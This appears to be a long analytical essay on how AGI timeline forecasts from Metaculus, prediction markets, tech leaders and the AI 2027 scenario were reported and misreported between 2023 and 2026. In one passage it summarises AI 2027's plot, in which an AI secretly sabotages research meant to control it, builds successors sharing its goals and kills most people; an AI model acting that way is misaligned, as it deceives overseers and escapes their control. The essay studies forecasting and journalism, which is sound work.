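In February 2026 two writers gave different years for the Metaculus AGI forecast. *The Five-Year Mirage*, dated 19 February, reported that the median on the site's "flagship AGI question" was 2031. *The Ghost in the Goalpost* gave November 2033 without identifying the question.

The November 2033 figure must be the median for the general AI question, because the other median was in 2028. It was probably a few months old. The general AI median was June 2033 at the end of October 2025 and could plausibly have slipped to November 2033 around the turn of the year, but by about March 2026 it had moved earlier, to August 2032.

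The 2031 figure is harder to explain because it matches neither question's median on a page saved within weeks of the newsletter. It is at least eight months earlier than the general AI median and more than two years later than the weakly general median. *The Five-Year Mirage* also put the weakly general median at around 2027, while the saved page lists April 2028, so both of its figures may have been out of date or approximate.

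A careful reader of both pieces would have concluded that the crowd's forecast had moved by two years or that one writer had made a mistake. She could not have told which, because neither piece gave both the wording of a question and the date someone checked it. "Metaculus users expect AGI in 2032" would have been close to the saved median for general AI, and "in 2028" would have been just as close to the median for weakly general AI.

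*The Five-Year Mirage* also misinterprets a percentile. It gives 2027 as the 25th percentile and explains that "one in four forecasters" expects AGI within 18 months. The percentile comes from the combined distribution, so it means that the crowd as a whole gives a 25% chance of AGI by then. If every user put the chance at 25%, the 25th percentile would still be 2027, but none of them would expect AGI by that year.

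### Market prices and announcements

Prediction markets produce probabilities for fixed deadlines instead of median dates. If a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens trades at 30 cents, someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance can expect to profit by buying, and such purchases push the price up. In a busy market, the price should settle near the traders' combined estimate.

*The Ghost in the Goalpost* reported two prediction-market prices in early 2026: a 9% chance on Polymarket that OpenAI "achieves AGI by 2027", and a 40% chance on Kalshi of AGI by 2030. It called the markets "more cautious still" than Metaculus, but the Kalshi price doesn't support this. The Metaculus forecast on 30 October 2025 gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2028 and a 50% chance by June 2033, which implies roughly a third by 2030. Kalshi's 40% is slightly higher, though the two events may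 not be comparable.

Prediction market prices may not be forecasts of when AGI will arrive, because a contract depends on the event in its rules. Polymarket's contract is about whether OpenAI *announces* that it has achieved AGI. OpenAI could announce AGI using a loose definition that most researchers reject, and the contract would pay. It could also build a system that beats people at everything but avoid the term, and people who had bet on an announcement would lose their money. Traders therefore have to predict how OpenAI will describe its products, and the company has commercial and legal reasons to choose its words carefully. When Greg Brockman said in September 2026 that he personally thought AGI had arrived, traders needed to know whether a personal opinion from OpenAI's president counted as an announcement, which no test of the model's abilities could have settled. *The Ghost in the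 Goalpost* wrote "achieves" instead of "announces", and so turned a forecast of a company statement into a forecast of a technology.

Long deadlines make market prices harder to read as probabilities. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 costs 40 cents and has four years to run, on an exchange that pays no interest, while a savings account pays 4% a year. A dollar in four years is then worth about 85 cents today. Buying the contract is attractive only to somebody who puts the chance of AGI above 47%, since 47% of 85 cents is 40 cents. Betting against AGI costs 60 cents and is attractive only to somebody who puts the chance below 30%. Traders with estimates between those figures would do better to leave their money in the bank, so the price could stay at 40 cents wherever in that range their estimates fell. Exchanges can reduce this problem by paying interest, but fees widen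 the range again.

Play-money sites don't require traders to tie up savings, but they can have very few participants. Manifold's copy of the general AI question had 23 traders and an "expected" date in 2036. Although the rules are the same, this date is not directly comparable with the Metaculus median of 2032, because an expected date is an average over all possible dates. A small chance of AGI in the 2080s or 2090s makes the average later but hardly changes the median.

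News organisations have started to use market data routinely. In December 2025 CNN and CNBC each announced an agreement with Kalshi, and in January 2026 Dow Jones, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal, announced one with Polymarket. Showing market prices works reasonably well for elections, because viewers already know what it means to win one. A price for AGI needs to appear with the contract's rules for what counts as AGI, which don't fit easily into an on-screen graphic.

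### How much weight to give a crowd

The best argument for platforms and markets is that they keep records. A forecast on Metaculus has a date, a written question and a public history, so anyone can check a newsletter's "2031" against the site. An expert who tells a reporter "about ten years" leaves much less to check. Crowds can also respond quickly to new evidence. The AI Impacts survey is better for learning what AI researchers as a profession think, but readers may have to wait nearly two years for results.

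It is less clear whose opinion the crowd represents. AI Impacts started with a list of published researchers and could compare those who replied with those who didn't. The roughly 1,800 people who had forecast on Metaculus's general AI question by October 2025 had all chosen to join the site and answer that question. People who find AGI plausible and interesting are probably more likely to do so. The Metaculus median of 2032 is 15 years earlier than the researchers' 2047, but this gap doesn't show how much self-selection matters, because the definitions differ and the researchers were surveyed more than two years before.

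Metaculus forecasters also get little feedback on AGI. The general AI question stays open until the end of 2199 unless somebody builds such a system first, so a user who wrongly forecasts 2032 may not be scored for a long time. A good record on short-term questions about elections or wars is some evidence of skill, but superforecasters with such records underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did.

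Forecasts on narrower questions can be checked sooner. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. These are not dates for AGI, but all three groups can expect to learn within a few years how accurate they were.

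## Dates from company leaders and well-known scientists, 2023 to 2026

Unlike forecasting sites, chief executives speaking in public usually give only a phrase, such as "in the next few years", counted from the day of the interview. To tell whether such a forecast has changed, a reporter must convert the old and new phrases to calendar years. Some reporters did not do this and reported revisions that had not happened.

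### Geoffrey Hinton's five to 20 years

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told Metz of The New York Times, in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, that he used to think AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and that he obviously no longer thought so. He gave no new date in that remark, which DW repeated in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field*.

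Hinton gave the new date on Twitter: "I now predict five to 20 years but without much confidence." He added that he might be totally wrong about digital intelligence overtaking people. In a round-up of AGI predictions, The Next Web (2023) printed nearly everything a reader needs in a few sentences: the range, the doubt, the older estimate and why he had left Google.

Other stories had different numbers because Hinton had given several. In March he had told CBS News that general-purpose AI "may be 20 years or less" away, down from 20 to 50 years, as Futurism reported. He later told NPR that it was "maybe only five years away", which Musto quoted for Fox News. AIM's *Superintelligence Timeline Now Shrinks to 20 Years* put the late end of his range in the headline and reported a 50% chance of superintelligence by then. Those odds mean superintelligence is just as likely to take longer or never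 come, whereas most people would take "five to 20 years" to cover nearly all the possibilities.

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that superintelligence could arrive in four to 19 years, which means 2029 to 2044. That range is a year later than the one he gave in May 2023, when he said five to 20 years, or 2028 to 2043. PPC Land's *AI pioneer warns of superintelligence takeover within next two decades* nevertheless called the new estimate a "significant acceleration" compared with those from two years before. Hinton probably didn't mean to revise his forecast and had just taken a year off each end of his earlier range. PPC Land's mistake is easy to understand, because he said in the same interview that AI had developed faster than he expected.

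By the autumn of 2026, many of the numbers attributed to Hinton were deadlines for regulators rather than arrival dates for AGI. In June, *AI 是新實體還是預測工具？* (2026), from Taiwan's TechNews, still reported that Hinton, then 78, expected AI to surpass human intelligence in his lifetime. In September, he came out of a closed meeting at the US Capitol and warned that there was "maybe a year" left to set limits, according to Fourlis (2026), in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a story for HuffPost Greece. In October, he gave a figure of one or two years in an interview summarized in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Hinton reasoned that governments need time to build rules and safety tests, and that they will have less of it if AI starts helping to develop the next generation of AI. A reader who mistook "a year left" for an AGI date would think he had moved his forecast to 2027.

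Hinton's critics can point to an older forecast from 2016, when he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's claim was about how well software would read scans, which the number of radiologists doesn't measure. He was probably wrong about the software too, at least by 2021. Constantin's *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (2026) reports that when NVIDIA's Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's predictions in 2026, Hinton replied in the press and joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI.

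### Musk, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis

In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AGI, if defined as AI "smarter than the smartest human", would probably come the next year, or within two years. AIM shortened this to superintelligence "within just one year" and set it beside a five-year forecast from Huang. Huang's forecast was for AI that could pass any test people take, a much lower bar than superintelligence, so the two forecasts were for different events.

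Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's claims, offered to bet Musk a million dollars that the prediction was wrong. After 2025 ended, AI Forecast Ledger recorded it as a miss. At Davos in January 2026, Musk said that AI smarter than any human might exist by the end of that year, and would by the end of 2027 at the latest.

Sam Altman wrote in September 2024 that it was "possible" that the world would have superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and that it might take longer. Some coverage reported that the world *will* have it by then. Two thousand days from that September end in March 2030 and five thousand in June 2038, so the forecast is less precise and less near than a count of days makes it sound. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", but gave no date. Axios' *AI's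 promised nirvana is always a few years off* cites a New York Times report that he told Donald Trump, shortly before the inauguration, that the industry would deliver AGI during the new presidential term. This forecast was for AGI rather than superintelligence, so readers would be wrong to conclude that he had moved his date from the 2030s to before 2029. OpenAI's best-known date since then, March 2028, is a target for a third event, an automated AI researcher.

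Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI and writes about "powerful AI", roughly a system that outperforms Nobel laureates in most fields. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he thought it could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. At Davos in January 2025 he made a firmer forecast of a less clearly defined event, telling The Wall Street Journal he was "relatively confident" that within two or three years people would see models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything".

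Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2023 that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". In 2025, news outlets usually reported that he expected it in five to ten years. On a podcast in January 2025, he said it was "probably a handful of years" away, defining AGI as a system that has all the cognitive capabilities of humans.

Even the usual sceptics gave dates fairly close to these. In late 2024, Hashim's *The media reckons with AGI* reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected AGI "within a decade or two". That means about 2034 to 2044, which is almost entirely within Hinton's range. LeCun disagrees with the companies mostly about method, since he doesn't think larger language models will lead to AGI.

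| Speaker and date | Event | Forecast | In calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, May 2023 | AI overtakes human intelligence | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" | 2028 to 2043 |
| Hassabis, May 2023 | AGI | A few years, maybe within a decade | By 2033 |
| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human | Probably next year, within two years | 2025 to early 2026 |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly "a few thousand days" | About 2030 to 2038 |
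| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | "As early as 2026", perhaps much later | 2026 at the earliest |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than people at almost everything | Two or three years, "relatively confident" | 2027 to early 2028 |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | All human cognitive capabilities | "Probably a handful of years" | About 2030 |
| Hinton, April 2025 | Superintelligence | 4 to 19 years | 2029 to 2044 |
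| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any human | This year, or next year at the latest | 2026 or 2027 |

### Always a few years off?

Axios argued in early 2025 that the industry keeps promising breakthroughs "right around a corner it never seems to turn". In this view, "a few years" is a convenient forecast because it is soon enough to excite people but far enough away that they will have forgotten it by then, so the speaker can make the same promise again.

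This describes Musk well, since in January 2026 he still expected AGI within two years. It doesn't fit Hassabis, whose date was no later in 2025 than in 2023. The few thousand days in Altman's forecast won't be over for years. Axios quoted all of its speakers accurately, gave Hassabis's definition of AGI and warned that definitions vary from company to company. But it didn't report any of the speakers' earlier forecasts, so readers couldn't check whether any of them had pushed back their dates.

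A date that slips a little each year also isn't proof of bad faith, since an honest forecaster's median can do the same. Axios cited chatbots' miscounting of repeated letters in long words as evidence that AGI was still far off. Such errors turned out to be a poor guide to how fast the technology would improve at other tasks. Later that year, AI Forecast Ledger records, an AI from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

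### Amodei and Hassabis at Davos, January 2026

On stage at Davos on 20 January 2026, the journalist Zanny Minton Beddoes asked Amodei and Hassabis whether they stood by the dates they had given her in Paris a year earlier. She reminded Amodei that he had forecast a model at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027. He replied that it was always hard to know exactly when something would happen, but that he didn't think the date would turn out to be "that far off".

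He reasoned that AI good at programming and research would speed up work on the next model, which would speed up work on the one after. He thought AI might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's job. But AI can't speed up some parts of that loop, such as chip manufacturing, and he saw "a lot of uncertainty". He could easily imagine the whole process taking a few years and found it very hard to imagine it taking longer.

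Hassabis said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", which Minton Beddoes had just described as a 50% chance by the end of the decade. He argued that programming and mathematics are easier to automate because a machine can check the answer, while a new chemical compound may need a slow laboratory test. He also thought AI still could not come up with a good question or theory, which is harder than solving a problem already posed. So the two men disagreed mainly about how much of research resembles programming.

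dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) has a summary above the transcript, which makes it easy to see what was lost. The summary opens with Amodei maintaining that Nobel-level systems "could emerge by 2026-2027". By its concluding section this has become "Amodei predicting AGI by 2026-2027". His "few years" is missing from both, and AGI is a word he tends to avoid. Hassabis's forecast came through intact each time, as 50% by the end of the decade. He had a number attached to his uncertainty, and a summarizer is much more likely to copy a number than "it's always hard to know".

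The summary did better on the rest of the checklist. It compared both men's dates with their earlier ones, and it mentioned Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, though not as a reason for caution about Amodei's forecast. It also reported that Amodei said he would prefer Hassabis's slower timeline because it would be better for the world, which makes it harder to explain his forecast simply as salesmanship.

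A week later Amodei published another essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which repeated his 2024 definition of powerful AI word for word, so readers can compare the two forecasts directly. Fortune (2026) reported that such systems "may materialize as soon as the next one to two years", which keeps both the "may" and the fact that this is the early end of a range. In October 2024 the early end had been 2026, also between one and two years away, so it was no closer than before and had slipped by about a year on the calendar. The late end had moved closer, if his remark on stage is a fair guide, because in 2024 he had allowed that powerful AI could take much longer. A headline that gave a single year could not have shown that both ends of the range had changed.

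### "AI will kill us in three years"

In November 2026, Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series named after Geoffrey Hinton, that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and "meaningful risks even in the next six to 12 months". Christiano is a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the technique of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. News coverage attributed his warning to someone else.

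On 13 November the Danish tabloid B.T. ran a story, based on one in The Telegraph, under a headline that means "Nobel Prize-winning professor warns: AI will kill us in three years". *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026) instead quotes the professor, Hinton, as saying that he had been telling people AI would become smarter than them, maybe within 10 years. He then went to Christiano's lectures and heard that it might happen within 18 months, which he found frightening.

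The headline therefore attributes the forecast to the wrong person and presents a high risk as a certainty. It also changes the event being forecast, because AI could take control without killing everyone, and could be smarter than people for some time before doing either. The page gives three periods (three years, ten years and 18 months) for events that the story never clearly separates.

Daily The Patriot's *AI could cause the end of humanity in the next 3 years* (2026), from Pakistan, kept "could" in the headline but also attributed the three-year figure to Hinton. Further down, it reported nearly the same warning from Christiano. The useful caveat that the predictions concern "potential risks, not certain future events" appears in the last sentence, which many readers don't reach.

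Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, for Forbes Australia, correctly named Christiano as the speaker and quoted both of his time frames in full. Field wrote that Christiano was "bringing forward the timeline" for a threat many people assume is decades away, but didn't give any of Christiano's earlier estimates, though one was available. Christiano had once bet against the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. Readers who knew that Christiano had been too cautious about AI progress might have taken his warning more seriously. They still wouldn't have known what he meant by "high", because some people call a 10% chance of catastrophe high and others would reserve the word for 60%.

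### Should reporters tell readers that AGI is near?

Journalists were arguing about these dates well before the Hinton Lectures. Hashim, who edits the AI newsletter Transformer, wrote in Nieman Lab's predictions for 2025 that most reporters met the subject with "an eyeroll and a scoff". He compared this with the coverage of climate change after 1988, when the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made warming was real and imminent. For decades afterwards, journalists gave too much space to doubters and too little to what should be done.

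Hashim's argument didn't depend on AGI arriving soon. He accepted that the forecasters could be wrong, as others had been before them. He argued that the people building AI sincerely expected to succeed, that independent scientists such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio took the prospect seriously, and that almost everybody who was thinking about the consequences worked for an AI company. In his view, if there was even a moderate chance that the forecasters were right, the public should have a say before the companies had made all the decisions.

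The climate parallel is weaker than this argument. Journalists failed on climate change because they presented a scientific consensus as an open dispute, whereas the AI Impacts surveys show that there is no consensus on the date of AGI. Hashim also blurred the disagreement. He wrote that many in the companies expected AGI within two years, that LeCun expected it within a decade or two, and that independent scientists "agree", but he didn't make clear which date they agreed with. Sincerity is a good answer to the charge that AGI is a marketing stunt, but sincere people can still be wrong about the year. These objections don't weaken the case for more coverage, but they do suggest that the coverage should report the spread of opinion and not replace dismissal with a single predicted year. Hashim also had a professional interest, which he disclosed, because he worked for Tarbell, an organisation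 that funds journalism about AI.

In March 2025, the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein published a conversation with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI. Klein said that "person after person" from the AI labs and from government had been telling him that AGI was "really about to happen". His sources expected it in two to three years. Kevin Roose, another Times columnist, wrote that month that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand". Soon afterwards he reported on the scenario *AI 2027*.

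The government sources are the strongest part of this case because officials have no financial stake in OpenAI. If they privately expect a drastic change within a few years, a columnist would do readers a disservice by waiting for experts to agree before writing about it. But officials learn much of what they know about AI from the companies, so ten sources who agree may represent far fewer than ten independent opinions. The claim that the change is "about to happen" also has no probability attached.

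The tech critic Max Read answered them that April in a Columbia Journalism Review interview, *Q&A* (2025). He disputed that the press was neglecting the subject, since the most prominent technology columnists at the biggest papers were "unquestionably non-skeptics". Both men may have been right, because Hashim had been describing ordinary newsrooms.

Read first objected to the term "AGI" itself. "I don't think it means anything," he said, because no widely accepted definition has a measurable component. He particularly disliked the idea of AGI as a threshold, like Dr Frankenstein throwing a switch, after which everybody agrees that it has arrived. He expected AI to spread through business and politics gradually, and wanted reporters to cover the changes already under way. He pointed out that people can drop the term without believing that AI is weak or useless.

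Like Hanna and Bender's complaint about the term, this objection applies much less to a report of Amodei's or Hassabis's forecast than to a columnist who writes only that AGI is coming, because both men defined the event they were forecasting. A reporter can do what Read asks and still print a date if she describes the event instead of writing "AGI".

Read's second objection was that journalists help AI companies raise funds when they tell readers that an economically transformative technology is imminent. He also cited OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which at the time let OpenAI end the relationship once its board declared that the company had achieved AGI. That clause is a good reason to be suspicious of an announcement that AGI has arrived, but it has less bearing on forecasts, because nothing in it, as Read described it, depended on what anybody expected to happen in 2027.

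The fundraising point is harder to answer, but reporters can address it in a sentence. The Verge's *Anthropic’s CEO thinks AI will lead to a utopia* did so in its opening paragraphs by setting Amodei's 14,000-word essay beside reports that Anthropic hoped to raise money at a valuation of $40 billion. The speaker's interest doesn't show that the forecast is false. Hinton quit Google before he published his forecast of five to 20 years, and his range overlaps with Altman's. The interests on the other side also deserve a mention. When Klein and Roose wrote their columns, their newspaper was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

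Frightening forecasts may also help a company sell shares, though this is less obvious. Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026 was a partial test. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, noted for Channel 4 News that Amodei had warned of AI-made bioweapons and human extinction, and that investors "piled in anyway". Paul Kedrosky, an investor Kennedy interviewed, thought many bought because they were nervous, as if this were their last chance to make money before something worse happened. If he is right, warnings can help a company raise money, as promises can, and news stories about either should mention the speaker's financial interest.

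## The AI 2027 scenario and its first coverage, 2024 to autumn 2025

### "AGI by 2027" before the scenario

Leopold Aschenbrenner popularized the phrase "AGI by 2027" in June 2024 with "Situational Awareness", a 165-page essay. OpenAI had fired him that April. He says it fired him because he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak.

Aschenbrenner claimed that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and repeated the phrase in the summary of his September 2024 seminar on the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page, *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He got the year by extending trends. The computing power used to train the best models was growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together, these trends multiply to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He also counted gains from "unhobbling",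 such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out tasks. In the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI's models had gone from roughly a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's. He expected another jump of that size in the next four.

The phrase "strikingly plausible" doesn't give a probability, but reporters who quoted it kept the hedge. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) used it in a list of ten takeaways, where it referred to models doing the work of an AI researcher, a narrower event than AGI. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* also kept it, and mentioned that Aschenbrenner had launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a more critical article on the legal site Lawfare, dropped the hedge. It said Aschenbrenner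 argues AGI "will arrive", which is a firmer prediction than he had made and easier to attack, and then questioned the assumptions behind the date.

### How the authors wrote a story set in 2027

On 3 April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story giving its "best guess" about what the arrival of superhuman AI might look like (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly. The scenario was the sequel to his 2021 blog post about AI up to 2026, which had turned out to be unusually accurate. His co-authors were the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

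The AI 2027 team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would most plausibly happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

Lifland wrote most of the first version in early 2024, as he recalled in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP. His median date for AGI at the time was 2038, according to a record of past forecasts that the AI Futures Project published later. The story's year came from Kokotajlo, whose median was then 2027.

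The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. In early 2026, its research on algorithms goes 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI. In March 2027, the company has a "superhuman coder", which does the job of its best programmer faster and more cheaply, and runs 200,000 copies of it. Research on algorithms now goes four times as fast as it would without AI. The speedup is tenfold in June and about 50-fold in September. By then AI is better than any human at AI research, and superintelligence arrives in December.

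Chinese spies have stolen one of OpenBrain's models, so the company leads China by only a few months. Its staff then find signs that the newest system is sabotaging research meant to keep AI under control. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, and the story has two endings. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, the AI builds successors that share its goals, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and people survive, partly through luck.

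Lifland gave several reasons for writing two endings, including a worry that readers of a single ending would think the authors more confident than they were. But the scenario gave no alternative to the date in its title.

### What the authors believed about the year

The authors' actual forecasts were public in April 2025, but in several places. Effective Altruism Forum user Manuel posted a copy of the original text, which includes a footnote on the authors' dates and a box about their forecasting method. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

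| Where | What it gave |
|---|---|
| Title | 2027 |
| Footnote | The scenario shows "something like our mode"; the median date for AGI is "somewhat longer" |
| Box on method | Superhuman coder: model's mode 2027 and median 2028; authors' modes 2027 to 2028 and medians 2028 to 2030 |
| Launch post | Intelligence explosion: Kokotajlo's median 2028; others' medians later in the 2020s or early 2030s |
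| Later record by the AI Futures Project | AGI, as of April 2025: Kokotajlo's median 2028, Lifland's 2031 |

No author whose median is on record gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and Lifland's median was four years later than the year in the title. Alexander called the story an "80th percentile fast scenario", which taken literally means about a one in five chance that events would move so quickly. 2027 could still be the most likely single year.

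One sentence in AI 2027 could easily have misled a careful reporter. The scenario describes AI going from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything during 2027. It calls this "roughly our median guess" and adds that the change could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster. That range makes sense only for how long the change takes, from about ten weeks to five years. A reader who thought the sentence was about the date would have concluded that the authors' median was 2027.

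The step-by-step method also tends to produce an early date. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* (2025), the AI Futures Project gave an example with three possible shocks: a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. A story made up of the most likely next steps leaves out all three, because each is unlikely on its own. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so at least one delay is more likely than not. Max Harms warned readers about this in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in April 2025, under the heading "Mode ≠ Median". He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody involved in the project expected events to go as fast as the story.

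AI 2027 kept its date even though Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by February 2025, before publication. Alexander explained that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year, and that it would be "annoying to change". Lifland similarly told AXRP that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. Attention was also a consideration. The team surveyed its members about the name, and Kokotajlo recalls that discussion had convinced him the title should be short and contain "27". One member has since said that "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better.

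On 22 November 2025 they added a paragraph to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that they don't know exactly when AGI will be built, that 2027 "was our modal (most likely) year at the time of publication", and that their medians were somewhat later. The footnote had contained nearly all of this from the start. By then, far more people had seen the title than could have read the footnote. The site had almost a million visitors in its first few weeks, while video adaptations had millions of views, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed Kokotajlo.

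### The first news stories

Kevin Roose of The New York Times visited the authors' office a week before publication. In his column, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), he called the scenario "rigorously researched science fiction" and said it turned the group's best guesses into plot points. Roose doubted that superhuman coders would automatically pick up the other skills they needed for general intelligence. He also quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who thought the forecast had no basis in scientific evidence.

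The column reported that the authors expected AI to surpass human intelligence "in the next two to three years", or by about April 2028. That was close to Kokotajlo's median but about three years earlier than Lifland's. The column gave no median, mode or range. The only probability it gave was Kokotajlo's estimate, from the year before, of a 70% chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity.

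Roose wasn't mainly to blame for this. Kokotajlo had told him, "We predict" that AI would be "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so", although he gave that date less than an even chance. Kokotajlo has since said that he also mentioned his slightly longer timelines in interviews, including the one with Roose. If so, Roose printed the vivid sentence and left out the awkward qualification. He did keep a condition that many later stories would omit. When Kokotajlo wrote his milestones on a whiteboard, the early-2027 date for a superhuman coder held only "if current trends hold".

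Six weeks later the same newspaper ran a much stronger headline, "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", on Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), the transcript of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. In the interview, Kokotajlo said it would be "more like 2028". The next day's newsletter, Douthat's *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?* (2025), described a forecast "envisioning" an intelligence explosion in the next two years, which is accurate for a scenario. But its next sentence said what the authors "believe" this would lead to, and a reader could easily think they believed the timing too. The newsletter's headline, with "by 2027", also put the event earlier than the scenario did, since superintelligence arrives there only in December of that year.

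The Times soon carried the opposite message, publishing "Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Anytime Soon" on 16 May. UCSF Neuro AI Lab's short note *Radically unpredictable times* (2025) called the two headlines "radically contrastive". The disagreement was real, but the headlines exaggerated it. Kokotajlo himself thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027, and neither headline allowed for this view.

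That month, Vice President JD Vance told Douthat in another interview that he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. He didn't give its title, which is presumably why the Guardian, in a story the Irish Examiner carried as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, wrote only that he "appeared to reference" it. The story connected the remark with the arms race against China, which doesn't depend on the year 2027. The same is true of Vance's answer that he didn't know whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control.

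The authors' most precise public statement of their odds was a bet. They had invited sceptics to wager against them, and Diego Basch bet $100 at even money that no superhuman coder would exist by the end of 2028. Because the bet had a defined event and a deadline, it was more informative to readers than "in the next two years", but the group bet jointly, and Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030.

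### Fiction, or a bad model?

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had offered to bet against Elon Musk's date for AGI, called *AI 2027* a "work of fiction" and dismissed some of its conclusions as "mumbo jumbo". He also argued that such stories help AI companies, which raise money on the belief that AGI is near. Other critics called it OpenAI's investor pitch, because a company losing about $5 billion a year needs investors to expect a future like the one it describes.

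AI 2027 had anticipated this criticism in its notes, where the team wrote that they had no wish to hype AI and hoped that what they depicted would not happen. This answers a charge about their motives, but not the point about fundraising. "Fiction" is a fair description of the form, and Roose had used much the same word without meaning it as an insult, but judging the forecast behind the story required examining the calculations.

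Steve Newman examined how fast AI research would progress after coding is automated. AI 2027 had estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and roughly a year with it. Newman objected that this would require every part of the research to speed up by a similar amount. If even 1% of the work stayed at human speed, the whole could never go more than 100 times faster. The AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by Ryan Greenblatt, who pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher is by definition better than people at every part of the job. He accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still be an important bottleneck.

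Other critics criticized the date of the superhuman coder. One of the two methods used to forecast it relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The calculation went from 30 minutes to a little over a working year, at 80% success, which is about 12 doublings. If every doubling took four months, all 12 would take four years. But the authors assumed that each doubling would be 15% easier than the one before. If each also takes 15% less time, starting from four months, the 12 doublings take about 23 months, from early 2025 to early 2027.

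Under this assumption, the starting point hardly matters. Suppose AI could manage only 30-second tasks at the start, one sixtieth as long. With a constant doubling time, the six extra doublings would add two years. With shrinking doubling times, they would add less than two and a half months, because infinitely many doublings fit into about 27 months. Peter Johnson raised this objection within weeks of publication, joking that the model would get from "a sloth with an abacus" to AGI in a few years. The AI Futures Project admitted that it had built the accelerating trend in a "quick-and-dirty way" and should make the trend's influence clearer. It replied that the curve was meant to apply only to recent AI, and that a second method, which added up the gaps between benchmark tests and real work, depended on the curve much less and had counted for more.

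In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, went through the code and published a much longer attack, "A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline model". Titotal, too, objected to a curve that shoots off to infinity, and found that the model fitted past data poorly and left out uncertainty about inputs that strongly affected its results. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance but said that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with the past. Lifland defended publishing even a flawed model, saying that it shows readers where an estimate comes from and lets others find the mistakes.

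Titotal found errors in the AI 2027 model, and the authors corrected it. In July Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He attributed the change to the corrections and to "downlift", a reference to a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

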